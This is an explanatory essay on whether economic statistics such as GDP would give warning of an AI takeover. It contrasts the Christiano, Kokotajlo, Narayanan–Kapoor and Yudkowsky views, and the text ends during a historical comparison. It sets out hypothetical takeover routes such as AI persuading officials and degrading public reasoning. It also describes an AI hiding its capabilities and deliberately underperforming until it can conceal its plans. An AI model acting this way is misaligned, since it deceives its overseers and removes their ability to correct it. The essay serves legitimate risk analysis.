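# Could an AI Takeover Happen Before Economic Statistics Show It?

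## What national accounts measure and what an AI takeover would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. An AI takeover is a lasting transfer of control over a society's important decisions from people to artificial intelligence systems. Nobody has observed one. Researchers who think one is possible disagree about whether economic statistics would show signs of it beforehand. Specifically, they disagree about whether people could lose control of their governments, companies and armies while GDP kept growing at two or three percent a year.

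Any answer needs to distinguish between what AI systems can do (capability), what the economy produces (output), and who or what makes the decisions (control). Each can change without the others. A country might have very capable AI and unchanged output, or booming output with people firmly in charge. GDP measures only output, and several later arguments depend on the rules for measuring it.

### How GDP adds up

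Suppose an economy has three firms. A farm grows wheat and sells all of it to a bakery for $300. The bakery sells 800 loaves to households at $1 each. A print shop sells 200 newspapers at $1 each and, for simplicity, buys nothing.

| | Purchases from other firms | Sales | Value added | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $0 | $300 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Bakery | $300 | $800 | $500 | $300 | $200 |
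| Print shop | $0 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $300 | $1,300 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |

Sales come to $1,300, but GDP is only $1,000. The wheat is an intermediate input, which the bakery uses up in making bread. The price of the bread already includes the cost of the wheat, so adding both would count the wheat twice. An oven, by contrast, lasts for years, so statisticians treat its purchase as investment, which is a final use like household consumption, government purchases and exports. (They subtract imports, which other countries produced.) A new data center also counts as investment, while the AI services that a company rents to run its office are usually an intermediate input.

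Statisticians can calculate the $1,000 in three ways. They can add up spending on final products ($800 for bread and $200 for newspapers), each firm's value added (its sales minus its purchases from other firms), or the incomes that production generates ($600 in wages and $400 in profits). The totals must agree because every dollar a household spends becomes somebody's income. When a household spends a dollar on bread, the farm receives 37.5 cents and the bakery keeps 62.5 cents, and each divides its share between wages and profit. The accounts treat any unsold bread as the bakery's investment in its own inventory, so the totals still match.

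In a real country, measured spending and income match only roughly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, estimates them from largely different source data. A gap between the two, called the statistical discrepancy, remains even after the most thorough revisions (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*).

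Excluding intermediate inputs can noticeably change measured growth. In the second quarter of 2026, real gross output, which corresponds to the $1,300 in the example, grew at an annual rate of 5.0 percent, while real GDP grew at 2.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Firms' use of one another's products must therefore have grown faster than final production.

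The income route also gives the labor share and the capital share, the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners. In the example, they are 60 and 40 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also puts the US labor share at around 60 percent and calls it remarkably stable for over a century.

### From dollars to growth

In the second year the bakery sells 808 loaves, one percent more than before, and the print shop sells 220 newspapers, ten percent more. All prices have risen by three percent. Households now spend about $1,059, so nominal GDP, which values output at current prices, has grown by 5.9 percent. Real GDP growth is the growth in quantities alone. Statisticians find it by dividing spending by a price index, the deflator, which here leaves real growth of 2.8 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate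 Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports American nominal growth of 6.2 percent and real growth of 4.3 percent for that quarter, and the same adjustment for prices explains the difference.

Real growth is a weighted average, and the weights are shares of spending. Bread takes 80 percent of what households spend and newspapers take 20 percent, so

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If newspapers had made up only two percent of spending, the same increase in their number would have added 0.2 points to growth instead of 2. A product can multiply or improve very fast without moving real GDP much if people spend little on it.

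Deflators also have to account for changes in quality. If the newspaper keeps its price but carries twice as much news, a quality-adjusted deflator treats this as a fall in price, so measured output rises. Without the adjustment, the improvement doesn't appear in the accounts.

Growth can come from more work, from more equipment, or from getting more out of both. Economists separate these by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income. If hours of work in the example rose by one percent and equipment by two percent, the inputs contributed 1.4 percentage points of growth (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2%). The other 1.4 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists often read TFP as a measure of technology, but it is calculated as a remainder, so it also includes errors in measuring output, labor or capital.

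### When the figures arrive

According to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an "advance" estimate of a quarter's GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90. The bureau revises its figures every fall. About every five years it makes a comprehensive, or benchmark, revision, which draws on fuller sources such as the Economic Census and may also change definitions.

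A government shutdown delayed the Bureau of Economic Analysis' first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 until December 23, twelve weeks after the quarter ended. That release, *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), put growth at 4.3 percent. Like most American growth figures, this is an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output grew by 1.1 percent within the quarter, according to the bureau's technical notes (2025).

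Early estimates of real GDP growth are usable but rough. From 2000 to 2024, they changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, between the advance and third estimates. Fixler and colleagues find an average change of 1.21 points between the advance and latest available estimates for 1999 to 2022. They also note that nobody can observe the true value of GDP. The bureau therefore tests its estimates for reliability, meaning how well successive versions agree, rather than for accuracy.

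The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows that the bureau first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, then revised it to 0.7 percent and later to 0.5. By November 2026 the figure was 0.2 percent, according to the chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Revisions can also turn a fall into a rise. In December 2025, Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* (2025) reported the official figure for the first quarter of that year as a contraction of 0.6 percent. Brown's chart shows a rise of 0.1 percent for the same quarter. Such reversals are rare. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2023) calculates that its early estimates get the direction of change right 95 percent of the time.

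The financial crisis of 2008 produced a much larger error. On January 30, 2009, the bureau announced that real GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. It changed the figure to 6.2 percent four weeks later and to 6.3 percent in March (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2009). Later revisions brought it to 6.8 percent, and on July 29, 2011, thirty months after the first estimate, the bureau raised it to 8.9 percent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2011). Without annualizing, the estimated fall for the quarter had grown from about 1 percent to about 2.3 percent.

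According to the bureau, some firms close during a recession, and others stop answering surveys or answer only in part. For the advance estimate, some sources also cover only two of the quarter's three months, so the bureau has to make assumptions about the third. Where data are missing, the earliest estimates rely partly on projections of past trends. These estimates are probably weakest when the economy abruptly departs from those trends, as it might if AI were transforming it.

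Still, even the first estimate in the 2008 case showed a severe contraction, and later revisions did not change the dates of the recession. Errors of one or two percentage points could easily obscure an acceleration from two percent growth to three, but they would be unlikely to hide one from two percent to ten. Publication delays could therefore hide a takeover that happened within a few months, but they are a poor explanation for missing one that took years.

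### What would count as a takeover

People already hand many decisions to machines. A pilot who lets the autopilot land the plane is still in control, because the pilot can take the controls back. Delegation becomes a takeover when it covers the decisions that matter most to a society and people can no longer reverse it.

An AI takeover could happen abruptly or gradually. Much of the research on AI risk has focused on an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals gain a decisive advantage over human institutions, possibly after deceiving their developers for a time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which AI takes over human roles in the economy, culture and the state because it does the work better or more cheaply, and people lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

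In either version, the date that matters most may come well before the takeover is complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, calls it the point of no return and defines it as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". That might be the day developers deploy a dangerous system or finish training it, or it might come years earlier, when less advanced AI sends events off course. Kokotajlo adds that it will probably be an extended period of declining influence rather than a literal day. Any warning sign, including GDP, may be accurate and still be useless if it arrives after the point of no return.

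GDP was not designed to measure who makes decisions. According to the Macmillan textbook chapter *National Income Accounting*, Simon Kuznets, who developed GDP's predecessor, gross national product, wanted concepts that could be observed and measured. Purchases and wages meet that standard because they leave records that statisticians can add up, but control over decisions has no price or unit of measurement.

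Suppose the bakery in the three-firm economy replaces all its bakers with machines it already owns and goes on selling the same bread at the same price. Wages in the economy fall from $600 to $300 and profits rise from $400 to $700. GDP stays at $1,000, provided that the owners spend what the bakers used to spend, but the full accounts would show that the labor share has halved. Now suppose instead that the bakers keep their jobs and their pay, but the owner lets an AI system decide what to bake, whom to hire and which politicians to fund. Every number in the table stays the same, even after the owner can no longer overrule the system.

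### Why a takeover might not show in GDP

A takeover could escape notice in GDP for four separate reasons.

An AI system might know how to double the bakery's production while the ovens it needs are still on order. If the system could already manipulate the town's council, it might take control of the town before the bakery's output rose.

Output may have changed without appearing in the accounts. If the print shop starts giving away an excellent AI news service, readers are better off, but statisticians have no sale to count.

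The accounts may show the change too late. The first estimate for a quarter comes a month after the quarter ends, and a reliable one may take years.

Finally, the accounts may be complete, prompt and correct but still contain no information about who has control, as with the bakery whose owner can no longer overrule its AI.

The remedy depends on which of these applies. Better accounting rules would help with unrecorded output, and faster data collection would help with late figures. But better GDP measurement would not help if output had not yet changed, or if people had lost control while the figures were accurate. People would then have to monitor AI capabilities or the decisions themselves.

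Researchers disagree about whether economic growth would give warning of an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects growth to speed up visibly before the most powerful AI arrives, with gross world product (GWP, or GDP for the whole world) doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo replies that the point of no return could well come years before growth accelerates, because the abilities needed to take control may differ from those that raise output, and may take effect sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that might "appear to be thriving by traditional metrics" while people steadily lose their say in what it produces and for whom.

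## The case that faster growth would come first and give warning

Christiano set out his forecast in the essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by length as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). Christiano instead turned his forecast into a test that people could apply to economic data. As quoted by the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

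Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. At 3 percent, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore mean four years of growth at about six times the normal rate. Errors in the early estimates would be far too small to hide such an increase.

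### Why weaker AI should raise output first

Christiano argues that somebody will build a very powerful AI system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The weaker system might not double world output in a year, but it could raise growth to, say, 50 percent. He expects the gap between the two to last years, rather than months or decades.

Competition then leads companies to use the weaker system, because a company that did not use a profitable system would lose business to its rivals. Competition also makes large jumps less likely, because if an easy change would make AI much more useful, one of the many developers looking for such changes has probably already made it.

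Christiano extends this argument from output to control by treating growth as an indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. If AI that is almost able to overpower human institutions can also transform the economy, the economy will already look very strange when AI that can overpower them arrives. In a passage discussed in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he adds that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by then. In his view, policymakers would have time to respond, but perhaps only a few years, and they could still fail if they had not prepared.

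Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet, so a modest change in design seems to have produced a very large jump in influence. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimizing it. AI developers will optimize for usefulness directly, so he expects it to improve more steadily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an AI takeover, thinks that small changes in design could still bring large jumps in ability.

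Christiano's reply is a good reason to give the chimpanzee comparison less weight, but it applies only to qualities that developers are trying to improve. Developers want AI that does profitable work, and few of them are trying to make it better at deceiving people or seizing power. By Christiano's own reasoning, those abilities could change abruptly even while economic usefulness improved smoothly.

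### How long the warning might last

The length of the warning depends on how fast AI's own output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI produces as much as people do. The table below sets human output at 100 in that year (year 0) and assumes it grows 3 percent a year.

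| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Growth reaches 6 percent three years before the one-year doubling begins and 11 percent two years before. That gives a government some warning, but not much time to pass laws or negotiate a treaty.

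If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only half as much as people. Total output would have risen by about 70 percent over the preceding four years, so the takeoff would fail the test. Even then, annual growth would have reached about 13 percent one year before the doubling began. The test is therefore an imprecise measure of warning, since a takeoff can fail it and still show up in the figures beforehand.

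Both examples assume that people put AI to work as soon as it can do the work. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar assumption explicit. She defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, it would rise to about 30 percent, and the economy would double in about two years and eight months. But if people were slow to use it, transformative AI could exist for some time while measured growth stayed at 3 percent.

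In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long the most important stretch of AI progress would take. It begins when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized it. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The stretch ends when AI could readily do all cognitive tasks. Davidson thinks that AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently by that point, "if it wanted to".

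Davidson's best guess is that training the final system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If human investment alone increased effective compute about threefold each year, this would take eight years. But AI would also speed up research on chips and algorithms. His simulations include that effect and try a range of values for each uncertain input, and they give a median of about three years. A tenth of them give less than ten months, and a tenth give more than twelve years. His personal estimate has the same median but a wider spread, with a 10 percent chance of less than about four months.

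These are intervals between levels of capability. The simulations ignore delays in deploying AI, and Davidson chose not to measure takeoff by GDP growth partly because bottlenecks might delay AI's effect on GDP or keep it small. He also warns that his model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. The estimate supports Christiano's claim that useful AI will come before overwhelming AI, but the median gap is three years, and much of the $10 trillion might still be unrealized when it ends.

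### Why full automation should speed up growth

The world economy has never grown at anything close to 19 percent a year, so the forecast needs an explanation. In today's economy, machines need people to work with them. A country can add machines quickly but not workers, so beyond some point each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Full automation would remove this limit, because machines could then do every task in production, including making more machines.

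Let K be the number of machines and A the yearly output of each, measured so that a machine with an A of 1 produces its own value in a year. Total output is A × K. The owners invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share δ of existing machines wears out each year. The number of machines therefore changes by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = s × A − δ

Growth equals the saving rate times output per machine, minus depreciation. Total output grows at the same rate as the number of machines, because each machine produces the same amount.

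If an economy has 1,000 machines, each producing output worth its own price in a year, and the owners invest a quarter of that output, they can buy 250 new machines. Over the same year 60 old ones wear out, leaving 1,190. That is 19 percent growth, enough to double output in four years. If every machine needed a human operator and the country had only 1,000 operators, the extra 190 machines would stand idle and output would not grow.

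The growth estimate depends heavily on output per machine. Halving that output lowers the estimate from 19 to 6.5 percent. To double the economy in one year at the same rates of saving and depreciation, each machine would have to produce output equal to its own value about every twelve weeks. Nobody can yet observe output per machine in an economy that runs without workers. Growth models with bottlenecks also give lower figures while people must still do some of the work. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that measured real GDP would follow the formula.

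The formula also describes an economy after full automation, and Davidson thinks AI could very likely have taken control by then. The formula gives a reason to think very fast growth is possible, but whether that growth would come early enough to serve as a warning depends on Christiano's argument about weaker systems.

### Warning through slow deployment

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect explosive growth. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. They think people will have time to respond to AI's dangers because its effects will arrive slowly.

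Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system gains power when people connect it to things that matter, such as hospitals, bank accounts or weapons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If so, a sudden advance in a laboratory does not suddenly give AI power, and society can still intervene at each step from the laboratory to wider use.

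Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this path into four stages, each with its own obstacles and its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | Researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Unreliability | Studies of how much the product helps users |
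| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organizations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Economic indicators come last. Someone who accepts this account should therefore expect surveys of AI use to give earlier warning than GDP.

Electrification is some evidence that businesses adapt slowly to new technology. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. According to Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote speech to machine-learning researchers, it took 40 years to work out that electric power allowed a completely different factory layout, organized around the assembly line. Early data on generative AI, which produces text or images, also show a gap between trying a technology and relying on it. A survey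 in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan notes that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

Averages like these may obscure the adopters that matter most. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the "AI 2027" takeover scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace of change. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own systems, so the obstacles that delay a hospital hardly affect them. Time spent using AI is also a poor measure of its influence, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

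The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. They add that much of doctors' other use of AI is for routine work such as transcribing notes.

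Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that whole economies adapt slowly. Their case that control would change hands just as slowly is weaker, because a few organizations make a large share of a society's important decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### What the two accounts share

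To Christiano, a decade of 3 percent growth would suggest that the most powerful AI was still some years away. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect about the same growth even if AI had become very capable, because most organizations would not yet have changed how they work.

They agree, however, that AI gains influence through use that people can see. In Christiano's account, companies sell AI services and output rises. In Narayanan and Kapoor's, institutions have to hand work over to AI, and the public can object while this happens. Narayanan says in his keynote that a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI has good goals. He wants policy to prevent that kind of deployment. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky don't think AI would need wide commercial use before it could take over.

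### What could prove each account wrong

Christiano's forecast fails if world output doubles in one year without having doubled over an earlier four-year period. It also fails, for practical purposes, if people lose control while growth is still ordinary. The forecast can become less plausible well before either happens. If the world economy grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything by 2028 must expect either growth that fast or a takeoff that contradicts Christiano's forecast.

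According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra mostly took the absence of accelerating growth as evidence that the most powerful AI was more than ten years away. Kokotajlo himself mostly took the case for its early arrival as evidence that growth would not accelerate first. The same growth figures can therefore reassure one person and leave another just as worried, depending on how soon each already expected powerful AI.

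Christiano has never been certain of his forecast. In a later online exchange, he put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at about 30 percent, and the chance of something closer to Yudkowsky's scenario at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo also recalls him saying that a fast takeoff is probable if human-level AI arrives within ten years, so Christiano's confidence in an economic warning depends on AI not arriving that soon.

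Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In 2025 they also expected the world to look much the same in 2027. A large, sustained rise in growth within a few years would count against their central claim more directly than a failure of these predictions would, because it would mean that organizations had adapted in years instead of decades.

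Narayanan and Kapoor also say that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, is the development most likely to prove them wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the field was nowhere close to it in September 2025. The guide concedes that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds, and that if the thesis fails, it will probably fail as a whole. Their index of essays, *at a glance*, shows them still applying the framework to lawyers and software engineers in 2026.

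By July 2026 Narayanan's position on self-improvement had shifted. In his keynote he said it was achievable in the laboratory and worth taking seriously, and he defended the framework as valid "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He did not accept that self-improvement would quickly transform the economy or produce superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years.

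## The case that control could be lost before growth accelerates

Christiano and Cotra both judged how close powerful AI was by its effect on economic growth. In a December 2020 essay, Kokotajlo objected that growth is only loosely connected to the event that matters most, the point of no return. He thought it "reasonably likely" that this point would come before world output began to grow noticeably faster, which he later explained as a rate of perhaps 9 percent a year or more.

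### Two sets of abilities and two delays

Kokotajlo could think of little besides AI that might speed up the world economy within twenty years. He thought space mining, fusion power and 3D printing were unlikely to do it, and that robots would do it only if AI made them better at seeing, moving and following instructions. Faster growth would therefore be an effect of AI and would come some time after the abilities that caused it. He compared using growth trends to predict AI with using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

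Loss of control and faster economic growth would both be effects of AI, but they might require different abilities, and those abilities might take different amounts of time to have an effect. AI that can manipulate a cabinet minister may be unable to run a warehouse, and a coup takes less time than building a thousand factories.

Let G be the date when AI has the abilities needed to speed up growth, and g the delay before growth actually speeds up. Let C be the date when AI has the abilities needed to bring about the point of no return, and c the delay before that happens. People lose control before growth accelerates if

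C + c < G + g

Statisticians also need time to collect and publish their figures. If p is this publication lag, the figures give

warning time = (C + c) − (G + g + p)

and a negative result means that the warning comes too late. The dates and delays below are illustrative, not forecasts.

| | Warning too late | Warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI can speed up growth (G) | start of 2028 | start of 2028 |
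| Delay before growth speeds up (g) | 5 years | 2 years |
| Publication lag (p) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Figures show faster growth | mid-2033 | mid-2030 |
| AI can end human control (C) | start of 2030 | start of 2033 |
| Delay before people lose control (c) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Point of no return | start of 2031 | start of 2034 |
| Warning time | −2.5 years | 3.5 years |

Even in the scenario where faster growth comes too late to serve as a warning, AI gains economically useful abilities two years before dangerous ones, much as Christiano expects. But companies take five years to put the useful abilities to work, and the dangerous ones arrive in the meantime.

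Growth can give warning only if the head start of the useful abilities (C − G) is longer than g − c + p. Davidson's median of about three years between AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could do them all is a rough guide to that head start. With a publication lag of six months, growth would then give warning only if its delay (g) was less than two and a half years longer than the delay before people lost control (c). The margin would be smaller if AI could take control before it could do every cognitive task.

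Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together. They would have to show that the two events require closely related AI abilities and follow those abilities after similar delays. This is a good argument against relying on GDP, but a weaker one for expecting the warning to be late, because uncertainty about these abilities and delays means the events could come in either order. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. To show that a late warning is likely, he needs specific reasons to think that AI could gain power sooner than it could raise output.

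### How AI could gain power without raising output

One reason is that political change may happen faster than economic change. Speeding up the world economy means designing and testing new products, building factories and displacing established companies, but influencing a government might require none of this. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, and suspects that politics can move faster than war.

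An AI system might be able to take control through persuasion, without winning an election or commanding an army. Kokotajlo argues that if its developers had used a faulty safety method, the system would only have to convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that its critics were too cautious. Some respected people would probably be saying so already, and the system could support them. A company or government that dismissed the risks might also use AI to win the argument, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

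Another reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. A political faction might pay $1 million a day for a brilliant secret adviser, but no company would pay that to replace an office worker. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government requisitions the country's main computing centers and helps to build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is poor at handling objects but good at predicting people, and it soon neutralizes its opponents. World output later accelerates gradually enough to pass Christiano's test, but only after people have lost control.

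Falling prices limit how long such a gap could last. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about fiftyfold each year. At that rate, AI thinking that costs $10,000 an hour would cost $200 an hour a year later and $4 the year after that. High costs alone might therefore delay mass use by only a year or two. Cortés took about that long to conquer the Aztec Empire (1519–1521), so a takeover could still happen within the delay.

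In a cold war between major powers, governments might also keep most of the best AI research off the market. Some investment would still appear in economic statistics, because governments would have to buy chips and build data centers, but the larger gains from using AI throughout the economy would not happen.

Kokotajlo also worries that AI persuasion tools could badly damage people's ability to reason together about what is true. The technical and political problems of AI might then become far harder to solve, even if no person or machine was trying to seize power. This is the vaguest of his routes, since he does not say how bad public reasoning would have to become before the damage was irreversible.

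Finally, AI research might accelerate. By the time one generation of AI tools had pushed economic growth above 3 percent a year, researchers might have used those tools to build several better generations, one of which could end human control very quickly. Kokotajlo describes a version of this in which robots and self-driving cars are not widely deployed for years, and growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

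People in that scenario get their warning from profitable products and rapid research rather than from GDP, and they are already alarmed about AI. Kokotajlo would call this a slow takeoff despite the sudden jump in growth. He prefers to define the term by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, whether many people take the risk seriously, and whether several groups have comparable AI.

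He gives no probability for any of these routes. Having several makes it more likely that at least one is open, but they are not independent. The political route, the expensive adviser and the damage to public reasoning all depend on AI being very good at influencing people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If they are right, much of the list becomes less plausible.

### Objections to Kokotajlo's argument

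One advantage of GDP is that statisticians already measure it. Kokotajlo replies that GDP is precisely defined but is the wrong thing to measure, and that even a vague definition of the right thing would be better. He is optimistic about finding better measures. For example, he says the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than world output.

A more serious objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so some economic effect should appear before any real danger of takeover. Kokotajlo answers that a few useful applications would not noticeably accelerate the world economy. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks people do, say 30 percent, to have that effect. It "doesn't seem crazy" to him that by then AI would also have automated enough tasks to make at least one kind of takeover possible.

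The 30 percent figure is a supposition, and it matters which tasks are automated first. If they were bookkeeping, translation and driving, AI might be no closer to seizing power. Companies would also automate 5 or 10 percent of tasks before they reached 30, and output would rise a little along the way. But a rise of half a percentage point could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the figures. The objection may therefore be right that some growth would come first, but that doesn't mean anyone would recognize it as a warning.

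Christiano was not persuaded by the essay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects companies to develop products with AI much faster than they developed earlier products. They could then deploy each generation of AI, and growth could accelerate, in the months or years before a much better generation arrived. This challenges the assumption of a long delay before growth speeds up. Neither of them settled the empirical question of how long that delay would be.

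### Yudkowsky on regulation and sudden change

Yudkowsky also expects no warning from GDP. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected ordinary growth of about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Much of his argument is that regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time goes to bureaucracy, so AI that designed one in an hour would barely speed up its release. AI could not easily build more houses where the law prevents people from building them. Perfect machine translation would remove only one of many barriers to trade and migration. He thinks the technology behind the first world-ending AI might also be good enough for a fully self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

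Regulation delays faster growth much more than it delays a loss of human control, because an AI system that was seizing power would not seek regulatory approval.

Christiano replied that there is plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block it, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answered that regulators in different countries tend to make the same mistakes, citing the rejection of open borders throughout the developed world. If even one large, permissive country used AI to grow much faster than the rest, regulation would no longer be a good explanation for the absence of a warning.

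Yudkowsky also expects a dangerous AI to hide what it can do. An AI that could conceal only 95 percent of its plans would have good reason to do nothing suspicious until it could conceal all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best strategy is to wait a year and pretend to be less capable. During that year it would do less useful work than it could, so the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow.

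These arguments stem from a disagreement about how technologies develop. Christiano thinks the most dangerous system will be only slightly better than earlier ones at anything it can do. Yudkowsky compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, which produced hardly any power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was almost able to sustain one. He also points out that the Wright brothers' airplane and the first atomic bomb were unusual prototypes that accounted for little of the world's spending on transport or weapons. Trillions of dollars might likewise go into ordinary AI while a small project builds the most dangerous system.

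Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in one year before any catastrophe, although he admitted that this might come too late to help. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own, but that his own view did not rule it out. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the world ended.

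GDP figures cannot confirm Yudkowsky's position in time to be useful, which is a weakness of the position. It predicts ordinary growth until an AI takeover, but the view that AI poses no such danger also predicts ordinary growth, so decades of it would be compatible with both.

### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo offers European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia that they did not rule. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world output did not begin to grow much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo argues that non-Western societies had passed something like a point of no return by 1700, when world output still seemed to be following its old trend.

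In an online discussion of the essay, a critic replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The critic measured growth by population, a rough stand-in for output before industrialization.

| Period | Population growth per year, United Kingdom | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

These rates look tiny by modern standards, but the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times if it had grown by 0.14 percent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000. Common estimates of the actual increase are closer to fifty times.

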